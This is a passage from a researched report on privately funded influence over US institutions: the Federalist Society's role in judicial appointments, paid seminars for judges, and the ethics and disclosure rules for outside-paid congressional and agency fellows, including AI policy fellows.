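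George Mason's center still runs seminars for judges, and its website lists Amazon, Google, Pfizer and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce among its donors. One recent event included a reading on the Supreme Court's "worst decisions" as ranked by conservative and libertarian scholars, who put *Roe v. Wade* second. Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge, told NPR that attending such events isn't unethical but that judges would do better to avoid programs with a particular ideological viewpoint. Keith Starrett, a Mississippi judge who had attended five George Mason events in three years, said he listened to speakers with a political bias and challenged some of them.

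A late report does little to protect parties to a case, because they can ask a judge to step aside over a sponsor's interest in the case only if they learn of the trip before the judge rules. Judges mostly enforce their own ethics rules, as two of the NPR reporters explained on air (Johnson and Dreisbach, 2024). After NPR's inquiries, the chief judge of the Southern District of Texas, where three judges had failed to file, told the court's clerk to routinely remind every judge of the requirement. The other 93 federal trial districts could do the same at almost no cost.

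## The Federalist Society: from student debates to judicial appointments

The Federalist Society reaches future judges while they are still in law school, two or three decades earlier than Henry Manne's economics courses for sitting judges did. It is an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, judges, professors and students, and Republican presidents now choose most of their appeals court judges from it. After Amy Coney Barrett joined the Supreme Court in 2020, justices with ties to the Society held six of the nine seats. The Society's donors pay for events, not government salaries, so it works quite differently from a fellowship.

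### Ford's lawyers

The Society's founders were reacting partly to a pipeline the Ford Foundation had built on the left. In 1959 Ford began paying for law school clinics, where students represent poor clients under supervision. In 1968 it funded a larger organization to spread them, and William Pincus, the Ford officer who had developed the idea, left Ford to run it. By the end of 1972 the organization had made 116 grants worth $4 million, according to Catholic University's *Clinical Legal Education in the United States of America Time Line*. The number of clinics giving course credit grew from 25 to 80 in the organization's first two years. By 1973 five-sixths of the country's approved law schools were spending substantial money of their own on clinics.

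Ford also paid for lawyers who brought test cases. In 1967 it began long-term support for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which had won the school desegregation case *Brown v. Board of Education*, and it then helped start similar funds for Mexican Americans, Native Americans and Puerto Ricans. McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president, said that law "must be an active, not a passive force". A 1975 survey covered 86 public interest law groups, which employed 589 lawyers. Donors had given them $61 million over five years, more than half of it from Ford, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy*.

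The Ford Foundation (2000), in its own history of these grants, describes the clinics as a "pipeline" for new public interest lawyers. Many of the clinics' clients had never had a lawyer before, so Ford clearly widened the range of people whom courts heard. But the lawyers it trained mostly leaned left. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal, complained that students gave free labor to left-wing law firms, though students also worked for legal aid offices and public defenders.

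Conservatives also had few allies on law faculties. They could win elections and still lack people to argue their cases or fill judgeships. In *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Somin (2009) considers the most important finding of Steven Teles's history of the movement to be that lasting legal change needs trained advocates and judges as well as voters who want it.

### Debates without positions

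According to *The Federalist Society's Influence on the Federal Judiciary* (Scherer and Miller, 2008), the society's first chapter opened at Yale in 1980 and its second at Chicago a year later. Their student founders, Steven Calabresi, David McIntosh and Lee Liberman, held a national symposium in April 1982 and set up a nonprofit the same year. The Olin Foundation was an early donor.

The Society was cheap to run. Its national budget was about $10 million in 2010, less than Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. In 2010 the Society sponsored 1,145 law school events for more than 70,000 people and nearly 300 other events for more than 25,000 lawyers, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Its budget was therefore roughly $105 per attendee.

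In their 1982 proposal, the Federalist Society's founders hoped that hearing conservative ideas argued well would lead others to question liberal positions. Many of the society's events are therefore debates with a liberal on one side. Senator Ted Cruz, a member since law school, told a 2020 hearing that every sitting Supreme Court justice had spoken at a society event.

The Society does not lobby, bring lawsuits, take positions on policy or endorse nominees. This makes it easier for liberals to accept an invitation. It also keeps the members together, because the Society never votes on issues that divide libertarians from traditional conservatives, such as drug laws and same-sex marriage. Most members do share a method, originalism, which holds that judges should give the Constitution the meaning it had when the country adopted it.

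### From campus to the courts

The Society now has more than 90,000 members and a chapter at every accredited law school. Students meet judges at its events, and some later clerk for judges who are members. Clerkships lead to the better jobs in the Justice Department, where officials help choose the next judges.

The Society's influence in government began with the Reagan administration. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, urged his department's lawyers to affiliate with the Society. By 1986 all twelve assistant attorneys general had ties to it, but it had few chapters for practicing lawyers, so these ties were often no more than sympathy or a speech to the group. Reagan also appointed the Society's three original faculty advisers, Antonin Scalia, Robert Bork and Ralph Winter, as judges. Under the first President Bush, Liberman worked in the White House and helped pick judges.

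In June 2016 Donald Trump publicly promised judges "all picked by the Federalist Society". Leonard Leo, the Society's longtime executive vice president, built the lists from which Trump chose three Supreme Court justices. Leo also came to control far more money than the Society did. ProPublica reported in 2022 that the businessman Barre Seid had given company shares worth about $1.6 billion to a trust Leo controlled.

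The share of judges who are Federalist Society members depends on which judges one counts and what one treats as a tie to the society. The table draws on Bird, King and McGee's *The Influence of Federalist Society Affiliation on Senator Voting* (2025), *Political Control of America's Courts*, a count that appears in Lynch's *The Conservative Ideological Drift of Federalist Society-Associated Justices*, and The Hill's newsletter The Gavel (2026).

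| Judges | Kind of tie | Share |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush's nominees, all federal courts | Affiliated | Just over 20% |
| Trump's first-term nominees, all federal courts | Affiliated | About 50% |
| Trump's first 30 appeals judges, to January 2019 | Some tie | 25 of 30 |
| All appeals judges, about 2023 | Active member | About 30% |
| Trump's second-term appeals judges, to May 2026 | Spoke or appeared at an event | All but one |

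An appearance at one event is a weak tie, so the last row somewhat overstates the Society's reach. The increase from Bush to Trump is more reliable because one team measured both presidents' nominees the same way.

### How members vote

Scherer and Miller compared members with other judges on the federal appeals courts. They used only cases that divided judges, in which someone dissented or the appeals court overturned the trial court. One set contained 923 votes, from 1994 to 2005, on whether courts should exclude evidence from police searches. The other contained 229 votes, from 1996 to 2006, on whether Congress had trespassed on the rights of the states. They counted judges as members if the judges had told the Senate so or if at least two newspaper articles said so. Their model was, in simplified form,

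log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bM + cI + (other factors)

Here p is the chance of a conservative vote, M is 1 for members and 0 for others, and I is the standard score for a judge's ideology, based on the records of the president and senators behind the appointment. The estimated b was 1.60 in the search cases and 1.90 in the states' rights cases, so membership multiplied the odds of a conservative vote by about 5 and 6.7, respectively. For a typical George W. Bush appointee, membership raised the chance of siding with the police from 41 percent to 78 percent and with the state from 66 percent to 93 percent.

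Given the standard errors, the 78 percent could be anywhere from about 62 to 88 percent, which would still be a large gap. But most appeals are unanimous, so a study of divided cases shows judges when they disagree most.

Komatsu and Collins (2025), in *The consistency of Federalist Society-affiliated U.S. supreme court justices*, analyzed almost 25,000 votes from 1986 to 2022. The seven affiliated justices were 11 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively than other Republican appointees, and they strayed from conservative positions less often. However, the study covers very few justices. Of the unaffiliated Republican appointees, only Anthony Kennedy and David Souter joined the Court after 1982, so the study largely compares one generation of justices with another.

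*Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (2026), by Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, covers far more judges. It compares Trump's appeals judges with those of earlier Republican presidents across 32,771 three-judge panels from 2017 to 2025. Like the study of Manne's course, it relies on random assignment within each court and year. Each additional Republican appointee made a conservative outcome about 7 percentage points more likely. Replacing another Republican's appointee with one of Trump's changed that likelihood by at most 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. However, Trump's judges dissented more often. When they sat with two Democratic appointees, they dissented about 8 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for other Republican appointees.

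This study didn't record membership, but it can serve as a rough check on the earlier one. If, for illustration, 80 percent of Trump's appeals judges and 40 percent of the other Republican appointees belonged to the Society, and membership moved every vote by 30 points, the two groups would differ by 12 points (0.4 × 30). The largest gap the researchers found was about 4 points. Both studies can be right if membership matters mainly in contested cases, but it can't matter nearly as much in the ordinary work of the appeals courts.

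### Influence or selection

Scherer and Miller offer two explanations for their result. The Society may attract lawyers who are already very conservative, which they call attraction, or it may change its members' views, which they call conversion. Their data can't separate the two, because presidents chose these judges partly for already being members, so there are no rulings from before they joined. Ash and colleagues could test the effect of Manne's course because its students were judges both before and after they took it.

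Some of the evidence suggests that the Society attracts like-minded people more than it changes their views. Republicans wanted judges who were tough on crime long before the Society existed, and members were still much tougher than other Republican appointees in the search cases. Members could have come to side with the police without the Society's influence.

The political scientist Amanda Hollis-Brusky (2015) thinks the Society also influences judges after their appointment. She calls it a "political epistemic network", a group of experts who share beliefs and work to turn them into policy. Its members write the articles and briefs that judges later cite. In *It's the Network* (2013) she traced this through 12 Supreme Court cases on federalism and the separation of powers. She also argues that conservative judges want the Society's approval, which stops them from drifting left as many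 earlier justices did.

Lynch tested the idea of drift with scores that place justices on a left-right scale based on their votes. Affiliated justices moved right by an average of 0.05 points a year, while other Republican appointees moved left by 0.07. At those rates, the two groups would move 2.4 points apart over 20 years, on a scale where the most extreme scores are less than 9 points apart. The pattern fits Hollis-Brusky's argument, but the data cover 15 justices, and two of the seven affiliated ones had served four terms or fewer.

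Ambition is another possible influence. *Are Trump Judges Different?* (Klerman 2026) examines lower court rulings on Trump's second-term immigration policies. Trump's appointees aged 55 or younger, who could still hope for promotion, voted for the government 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for his older appointees. With only 19 votes in all, a few different rulings could change these percentages considerably. If further cases confirm the pattern, the president would have influence over these judges that doesn't depend on the Society.

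Selection probably accounts for most of the gap in votes. The Society's influence seems to come earlier, through the arguments it has made respectable and the young lawyers who learn them, and is harder to measure.

### An open debate and a short list

A student at a Federalist Society event may well hear a better argument against originalism than some liberal students hear for it. But Republican presidents almost never nominate the liberal speakers as judges, or conservative lawyers who stayed out of the Society. The list of nominees depends on who the members are, so open debate at Society events does not widen it.

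Politicians treat affiliation with the Society as a sign of a nominee's views. Bird and colleagues studied 35,602 Senate votes on judicial nominees from 1991 to 2020 and found that Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to support affiliated nominees. Republican senators supported them whether or not the senators had ties to the Society themselves. For Republican presidents, choosing affiliated nominees reduces the risk of another David Souter, a George H. W. Bush appointee who often voted with the liberals. Since 1982, Republican presidents have chosen only three Supreme Court nominees without ties to the Society: Kennedy, Souter and Harriet Miers.

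Once Federalist Society membership helps a career, ambitious conservatives have a reason to join whatever they think of originalism, and those who don't join have a worse chance of a judgeship. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so even if all 90,000 of the Society's members were practicing, they would be about 7 percent of the profession.

This narrowing is milder in a court than in a congressional office, because judges hear lawyers for both sides in every case, while an aide may hear only one adviser. Members also disagree more than their shared label suggests. On the scale that Lynch used, recent scores ran from 0.4 for Barrett to 3.1 for Clarence Thomas, and all three of Trump's justices were well to the left of Thomas and Samuel Alito. But judges choose how to read the Constitution, and presidents of one party now pick almost entirely from people who favor the same method.

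### The defenders' case

Defenders argue that the Society widened the range of views in a profession that had been one-sided. Before it existed, a conservative student at an elite law school might never have met a professor who took originalism seriously. Now that student can join a chapter, and classmates who disagree can hear the case for originalism too. Defenders say the Society did for conservatives what the Ford Foundation had done for liberals, with much less money. The argument is strong for law schools but weaker for judicial appointments, where members of the Society have largely replaced other Republicans.

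Defenders also point to the quality of the judges. Choi and Gulati (2025), in *How Different Are the Trump Judges?*, compared active appeals judges from January 2020 to June 2023 on how much they wrote, how often other judges cited them and how independent they were. They found that Trump's judges did not underperform and thought they might have exceeded expectations. Judges who write a lot don't necessarily judge well, but the result counts against the charge that loyalty to a network mattered more than ability in choosing them.

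Responding to the charge that Trump had outsourced the choice of judges to the Society, Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, said "Damn right." A Cato Institute scholar recalled that Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, preferred to say the choice had been "insourced," because McGahn's own staff shared the Society's outlook. McGahn's version is probably more accurate. The Society never needed to endorse anyone because its members were by then working in the White House.

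### The American Constitution Society

Liberal lawyers founded the American Constitution Society in 2001 as a counterpart to the Federalist Society, and it also has law school chapters and holds events. In 2020 a committee of the federal judiciary proposed barring judges from belonging to either group. Four appeals judges wrote a letter of protest, which 206 other judges signed, according to *Federal Judges Push Back on the Judicial Conference's Advisory Opinion No. 117* (2020). The committee dropped the proposal.

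The newer group has had much less effect on appointments, most likely because liberals needed it less. A young liberal lawyer could already build a career through a sympathetic faculty, a clinic or one of the groups Ford had funded, so joining added little to a résumé. A Democratic president had many other places to look for judges. Liberals also have no method of interpretation as widely shared as originalism is among conservatives, so membership is a weaker predictor of how someone would rule.

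The American Constitution Society started about 20 years after the Federalist Society, and its first student members have only recently reached the usual age for a judgeship. It has spent part of its effort attacking the conservative legal network. Its *Dark Money and the Courts* (2019) collects reports on the secret donors behind conservative judicial campaigns. Disclosing those donors would be valuable, but it would not train liberal lawyers to become judges.

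### Trump's break with Leo

In 2005, conservative lawyers defeated George W. Bush's nomination of Harriet Miers, his White House counsel, to the Supreme Court. According to City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business*, the movement had spent decades preparing candidates and saw her main qualification as loyalty to Bush. Bush accepted her withdrawal and nominated Samuel Alito instead.

Twenty years later, the president was the one complaining about the network. In 2025, after a court blocked most of his tariffs, Trump called Leo a "sleazebag". He repeated the insult in February 2026 and accused Leo of boasting that he had rigged the legal system. Trump complained that judges the network had recommended were not loyal enough to him. They have ruled against him. In the immigration cases Klerman studied, Trump's lower court appointees voted against the government 42 percent of the time and his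 Supreme Court appointees a third of the time.

The break has so far changed little about whom Trump appoints. Sixteen months into his second term, Emil Bove, one of his former personal lawyers, was the only confirmed appeals judge who had never appeared at a Society event, though he did speak with the Society's president after his nomination. Senior Justice Department officials continued to speak at the Society's conferences.

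Trump could do without Leo, but to replace the Society he would have to find dozens of experienced conservative lawyers who had stayed away from it, and after 40 years there aren't many. Still, the Society cannot make judges serve the president who appointed them, because they have jobs for life. A president who wants obedience therefore has some reason to look elsewhere, and Trump has begun to do so by nominating three of his own former lawyers to the appeals courts. But one of the three, Justin Smith, had sat on the boards of four groups linked to Leo, as McNeil (2026) reported in *8th Circuit nominee Justin Smith is deeply entrenched*.

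## Rules on outside-paid staff, how well they work, and public alternatives

A federal judge who attends a privately paid seminar must report it within 30 days. The House of Representatives has no such public reporting rule for a fellow who spends a year in a member's office on a private salary. The Senate has one, but many offices ignore it. Fellows in federal agencies have separate rules. The House, Senate and agency rules were all written mainly for sponsors who might make money from a fellow's work.

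### The House rule

In 1977 a House commission concluded that no private corporation or other outside party should pay for the House's official business, and the House adopted what is now Rule 24. The rule covers services as well as money, so a company can't lend a member a lawyer or pay the lawyer's salary.

Educational fellowships are an exception. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) sets out the conditions in a 1990 letter. The program must mainly benefit the fellow rather than the office, and it must not give special interests an undue advantage. An organization with no ties to the office should run it. Members may choose their own fellows but may not raise money for a program that places fellows with them. They should not assign fellows duties that bring any "direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization".

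The letter defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career education program who still gets a normal salary from an employer. An engineer on a year's loan from a university or a company fits that definition, but most Horizon fellows don't, because they leave their jobs and draw a salary from an organization that exists to place them. Offices also seem unlikely to take on AI specialists mainly to educate them. One fellow told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that fellows look like "a year's worth of free work from some very competent people".

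The committee encourages members to get its approval for a fellowship program but doesn't require it.

### The Senate rule

Under Senate Rule 41 (*United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*), anyone who works full-time for a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year without being a government employee must sign an agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If a person works for an office for more than four weeks and anyone other than the federal government pays them, their supervisor must report who pays and how much. The supervisor files this report when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves. The supervisor doesn't have to report people who work less than eight hours a week.

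The Senate also bars fellows funded primarily by "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interest, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. Fellows who earned at least $150,160 in 2025 had to disclose their personal finances. That requirement covers a senior Horizon fellow on $190,000 but not a mid-level fellow on $130,000.

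### Agencies and the 1970 act

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* stated that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies, and the Washington Examiner later repeated this. The part about Capitol Hill appears to be wrong. The act's list of eligible bodies, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, includes executive agencies, the courts, the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the defunct Office of Technology Assessment, but not members' offices or committees. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office would hardly qualify as one.

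The mistake matters because the act brings stricter law with it. Fellows in Congress depend on the two chambers' ethics rules, while the act's fellows come under the criminal conflict-of-interest laws that bind executive branch employees. Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Governing by Assignment*, explain how four of these laws apply:

- Section 209 bars employees from taking a salary for their government work from anyone else. It does not stop a home institution from paying a fellow, because the 1970 act specifically allows the two to share the cost.
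- Sections 203 and 205 stop fellows from representing other people or organizations in their dealings with the government.
- Section 208 keeps fellows out of any "particular matter" in which they or their home institution have a financial interest.

Section 208 has caught some real conflicts. From 2011 to 2014 the deputy director of a housing industry nonprofit ran the policy division of the federal office that regulates public housing. The department's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest". But section 208 covers only particular matters, such as a grant, a contract or a rule aimed at a specific group. It doesn't cover broad policy that affects a large and varied group, or interests that aren't financial.

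An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The program gets little oversight. By 1989 the personnel office had two full-time staff overseeing it, and in 1996 the office stopped requiring agencies to send it copies of their agreements. Some positions require fellows to publicly disclose their finances, but fellows with ad hoc duties usually don't have to. Outsiders can request the agreements under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how the Washington Examiner got the documents on Ben Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House.

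Cui and colleagues still strongly support these assignments, because agencies often can't get technical experts any other way. They propose that department heads approve the more senior assignments and that agencies publish more about them. That seems a sensible balance, since a part-time statistician and the head of a policy office pose very different risks.

### How well the Senate rule works

In April 2016 POGO examined all 2,014 fellowship forms on file at the Senate's public records office, some dating from 1988. POGO reported in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* that about 27 percent of the forms didn't name the source of the fellow's pay and about 24 percent didn't give the amount. The House kept no such records.

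POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, from 2018, lowered those figures to 16 and 17 percent of the supervisors' reports. The first count probably included the signed agreements, which are a separate form. Of 442 newer reports, from April 2016 to July 2018, 14 percent lacked the source and 14 percent lacked the amount, so the publicity had made little difference.

A bigger problem is that offices never filed some forms. POGO identified the missing forms by comparing the Senate's files with the alumni lists of the AAAS and American Political Science Association fellowship programs.

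| Program | Senate placements | At least one form on file | Both forms on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, 2008–2018 | 230 | 42% | 30% |
| American Political Science Association, 2010–2018 | 89 | 37% | 26% |

If 42 percent of AAAS fellows had a form on file and 14 percent of reports left out the payer, the public could identify the payer for only about 36 percent of the fellows (0.42 × 0.86). The true share was probably lower, because some of those fellows had filed only the agreement. Compliance improved a little. Half of the 26 AAAS fellows in the Senate in 2017–18 had filed both forms.

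Even a complete report may not name the original funder. One fellow's form named AAAS as the payer, although the money came from an engineering society. Another program correctly listed itself, but its sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute, which the rule doesn't require it to disclose. A Horizon fellow's report would name Horizon, and a reader would have to look for Horizon's funders in tax filings. As earlier sections showed, some of those filings identify only a donor-advised fund.

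POGO's clearest example of a conflict of interest involves Senator Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican. The contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory had kept at least one fellow in his office every year since 2006. Alexander became the senior Republican, and then the chairman, of the subcommittee that sets the laboratory's budget. In 2015 he led an effort to exempt the national laboratories from a law on wasteful computer spending, while a fellow whom the contractor paid $168,000 was writing science and energy legislation for him. POGO didn't show that the fellow worked on the exemption. But the Senate rule is meant to prevent this kind of arrangement, and the office could see from its own forms who was paying the fellow.

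### What has changed since 2016

In *Congress* (2016), a letter to House members, POGO and five other groups asked the House to copy the Senate's disclosure rule. Most of the other groups, such as the National Taxpayers Union, campaign for smaller government, so support was not limited to the left. During the Covid pandemic, Tim Stretton of POGO repeated the request to the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. The committee's *Recommendations to Increase Staff Capacity, Diversity and Inclusion* (2021) proposed a coordinator for interns and fellows, and better access to phones and laptops. None of its 20 proposals dealt with who pays fellows.

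The House finally adopted new fellowship rules for security reasons. Its Sergeant at Arms, who is responsible for security, had warned that not knowing who funds fellowships "could create a significant vulnerability", because people who wanted to infiltrate Congress could offer an office a free fellow. The rules took effect on January 3, 2026, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025). An office must now submit a signed form certifying that the fellowship follows House rules before the fellow can get a House ID or network account. Fellows may serve no more than 12 months in any five-year period.

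The House should therefore at least know how many fellows it has, and a missing form now has an immediate consequence, unlike under the Senate's rule. But the committee's description doesn't mention naming the funder or publishing the form, so the change may not fix the weakness that prompted it. The time limit stops a sponsor from keeping someone in an office for years, as the engineering society did for nearly four years with Senator Harry Reid. But it also rules out a second year in the House for a Horizon fellow, who would have to leave just as the work became familiar.

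The Senate doesn't appear to have changed its system. When Stretton testified, people still had to visit the records office to see the forms.

### When the donor doesn't want money

Fellows agree to follow the Senate's code of conduct, which Budget Counsel reproduces. It bars staff from promoting a bill whose main purpose is to further only their own "pecuniary interest", or that of their family or a small group they belong to. The law for agency staff refers to a "financial interest", and a foundation that wants the government to prevent an AI disaster has neither kind of interest.

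Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy told Politico that it was "misguided" to think the funder or its grantees were after money, and he was probably right. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, had a different worry. He asked people to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation. Most people who objected to that would be worried about the committee's influence on policy rather than its profit.

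Stretton argues that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Applied strictly, this rule would end most specialist fellowships, since an AI fellow couldn't work on AI. In 2018 and 2019, POGO's own fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and its staff discussed only pay and other employment matters with them. Stretton reports in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* that these limits were not an undue burden, but the program was small, with two fellows in the summer of 2018.

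### One fellow under each rule

Suppose an engineer leaves a technology company for a fellowship. A nonprofit that gets 70 percent of its money from one couple's foundation pays the engineer $130,000. The couple believe that advanced AI could kill a great many people, and they own shares in an AI developer. The engineer's host office wants a bill that makes developers test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities.

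In the House, the engineer can almost certainly write the bill. The sponsor is the nonprofit, which gains nothing from the tests. The couple might gain if testing costs hurt their company's smaller rivals, but the 1990 letter doesn't address donors who fund a sponsor. The office submits its form, and the public doesn't have to be told about the couple.

In the Senate, the engineer signs the agreement, and the supervisor reports the nonprofit's name and the salary. Whether the engineer may write the bill depends on how the office reads the guidance:

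| How the office reads the guidance | May the engineer write the bill? |
|---|---|
| Only the direct payer counts, and a nonprofit is not a company, individual or industry | Yes |
| The couple count as the main funder, and only financial interests matter | No, because of the shares |
| The same, but the couple have sold their shares | Yes |
| The couple count, and so does their wish to prevent a disaster | No, with or without shares |

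The Senate Ethics Committee gives a broader version of the rule in an FAQ answer on the same page. It says that a fellow whose program has outside funding may not work on issues related to the funder's interests, whatever kind of funder it is. Taken literally, that would bar nearly every specialist fellow from working on their own subject. Senators have openly hosted Horizon fellows to work on AI, so offices evidently use one of the looser readings. The supervising senator makes the judgement and also benefits from the fellow's free work.

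If the couple cut their share to 40 percent and two foundations with the same opinions supplied the difference, no single individual would be the main funder. The restriction would no longer apply, although the engineer's advice would be the same. Similarly, technology companies supplied only about a third of the money for the 2023 AAAS cohort, so its fellows could presumably work on AI.

A donor can also give up the profit without selling the shares. Dustin Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from his investment in Anthropic would go to philanthropy. This removes the personal gain, but his foundation would have more to spend on the same cause if Anthropic did well.

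At an agency, the engineer could help write a general testing policy, but Section 208 would apply if the agency were deciding whether to give the nonprofit a grant.

### Other safeguards

Since a ban on conflicts works badly for donors with a cause, most of the remaining proposals try to expose or dilute their influence.

| Safeguard | How it helps | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of fellows and funders | Others can allow for the donor's views | Low | Good from lobbying, if someone audits it |
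| Several donors per program | No single donor can close the program | More fundraising | Good for stability, poor for variety of views |
| Published selection criteria | Critics can spot a slanted search | Almost none | One or two examples |
| Balanced placement | Both parties get fellows | Turning away willing offices | Good for parties, none for views on AI |
| Cooling-off period | Former fellows can't lobby their old office | Some candidates may not apply | Very little |
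| Outside evaluation | Shows what the program changes | Money and several years | Hardly any program has tried it |

Lobbying disclosure is the best model for a register. GAO, Congress's audit agency, checks lobbyists' reports every year, most recently in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*. *2018 Lobbying Disclosure* (2019) found that most lobbyists could document the key parts of their reports. GAO draws a random sample from a database that anyone can download, interviews the lobbyists and asks for their records, but nobody audits the Senate's fellowship forms this way.

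Disclosure forms also need to include the right questions. The Investigative Reporting Workshop, a journalism organization, found that nearly 17 percent of the forms for congressional witnesses from 2015 to 2018 omitted the required question about foreign funding. Fellows should have to disclose their program's largest donors as well as the program. Donors who use a donor-advised fund would have to let the program name them, and some might stop giving, which is a real drawback.

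Horizon's published criteria helped outsiders check the program for bias. The critics' best evidence of a slant was its own 2022 description of the candidates it welcomed, though this also promised not to expect "any particular worldview". The language was gone from Horizon's fellowship page by the time Politico wrote about it. But a program can remove such language without changing its reviewers' preferences, so TechCongress's plan to have an independent board judge anonymized applications was probably a stronger safeguard.

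Stretton proposed that former House fellows should not lobby their old office for a year. A related rule on disclosing job negotiations has a discouraging record. Common Dreams (2017) reported that at least 24 members of Congress left for outside jobs during the 2015–16 session, but Public Citizen found only one public disclosure of job negotiations. A lobbying ban would also miss most of the people who worry Horizon's critics, because a former fellow at a think tank can brief the old office on a new report without counting as a lobbyist.

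An evaluation would be the most informative safeguard and needn't be very expensive. It could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60 percent of the fellows and 40 percent of the others worked in government three years later, the study would need about 95 people in each group, or three cohorts of 35, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a change in what officials hear would be much harder. An evaluator, preferably one not funded by the program's donor, would have to ask host offices which arguments they had heard before and after a fellow arrived.

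### What public expertise would cost

Congress could instead pay for the experts itself. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a new technology assessment office would cost close to $100 million a year, more than twice the old one's cost in today's money. First Branch Forecast's *What's in the Senate Appropriations Committee's 2019 Leg Branch Approps Bill* (2018) described a Senate spending bill as a step toward restoring the old office's function, and GAO set up its technology unit the next year. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls that unit "better than nothing".

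For comparison, a mid-level Horizon fellow costs about $150,000 a year, including benefits and training money. At that rate, Congress could hire one AI specialist for each of its 535 voting members for about $80 million a year. But House offices would have to give up another staff member to make room unless the House raised its limit on permanent staff. Each aide would also help only one member, who would probably pick someone like-minded, whereas both parties would share an assessment office.

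Larger committee staffs are a compromise. Irwin reports that technical knowledge in the House usually starts with committee staff, who brief members, and that personal aides then adapt it to their boss's priorities. One committee expert can therefore reach dozens of offices. But the majority party hires most committee staff, so many of the experts may lose their jobs when control changes.

Other countries have kept more of this expertise in public hands. Transformer reports that Germany never closed its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could compete for researchers. Horizon's rapid response program also pays above government rates, but Britain's higher salaries come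 from public funds, and the public can see what they cost.

Public funding didn't settle the argument over staff members' views. In 2023 Politico reported that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI. If that was right, a government can hire from the same narrow pool as a foundation when few other people have the skills or apply.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced in October 2026 that he was hiring his own AI fellow, which is the cheapest public option. Congressional offices don't usually create their own fellowships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices*. Moran's fellow will join his personal staff for the Congress that starts in January 2027, so no donor will be involved. Moran doesn't sit on the committees that handle most AI bills and can't rely on their experts.

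This hire involves no donor, but Moran will presumably still want someone who agrees with the AI bills he has backed. He wrote one that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and co-sponsored another that would require them to be able to shut their models down. Voters in his district can at least hold him responsible for his choice.

### Why Congress hasn't paid

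Congress sets its own budget, and Kosar notes that it could give its support agencies any amount it wanted. Its whole budget is a tiny share of federal spending. But voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to defend hiring more. Newt Gingrich's Republicans closed the Office of Technology Assessment as part of a campaign for smaller government, and no one lost an election because of it.

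POGO cites Brookings Institution figures showing that House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015. In a 2019 survey, aides in members' offices had been in their jobs for 2.5 years on average. The modernization committee named low pay as one of the main reasons people leave. Temporary workers fill part of the gap, but First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that only 13 percent of House interns since 2009 have stayed or come back.

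The benefits of public expertise are also spread across Congress, so each member gains little. A neutral office helps a member's opponents as much as the member, and a better-informed Congress doesn't help anyone win a primary, whereas a free fellow helps one office immediately. Offices that can get an AI specialist from Horizon for a year have less reason to fight for money to employ one, although nobody has measured how much less. The main example of Congress taking over the funding is the House's digital service, which began as a TechCongress fellowship.
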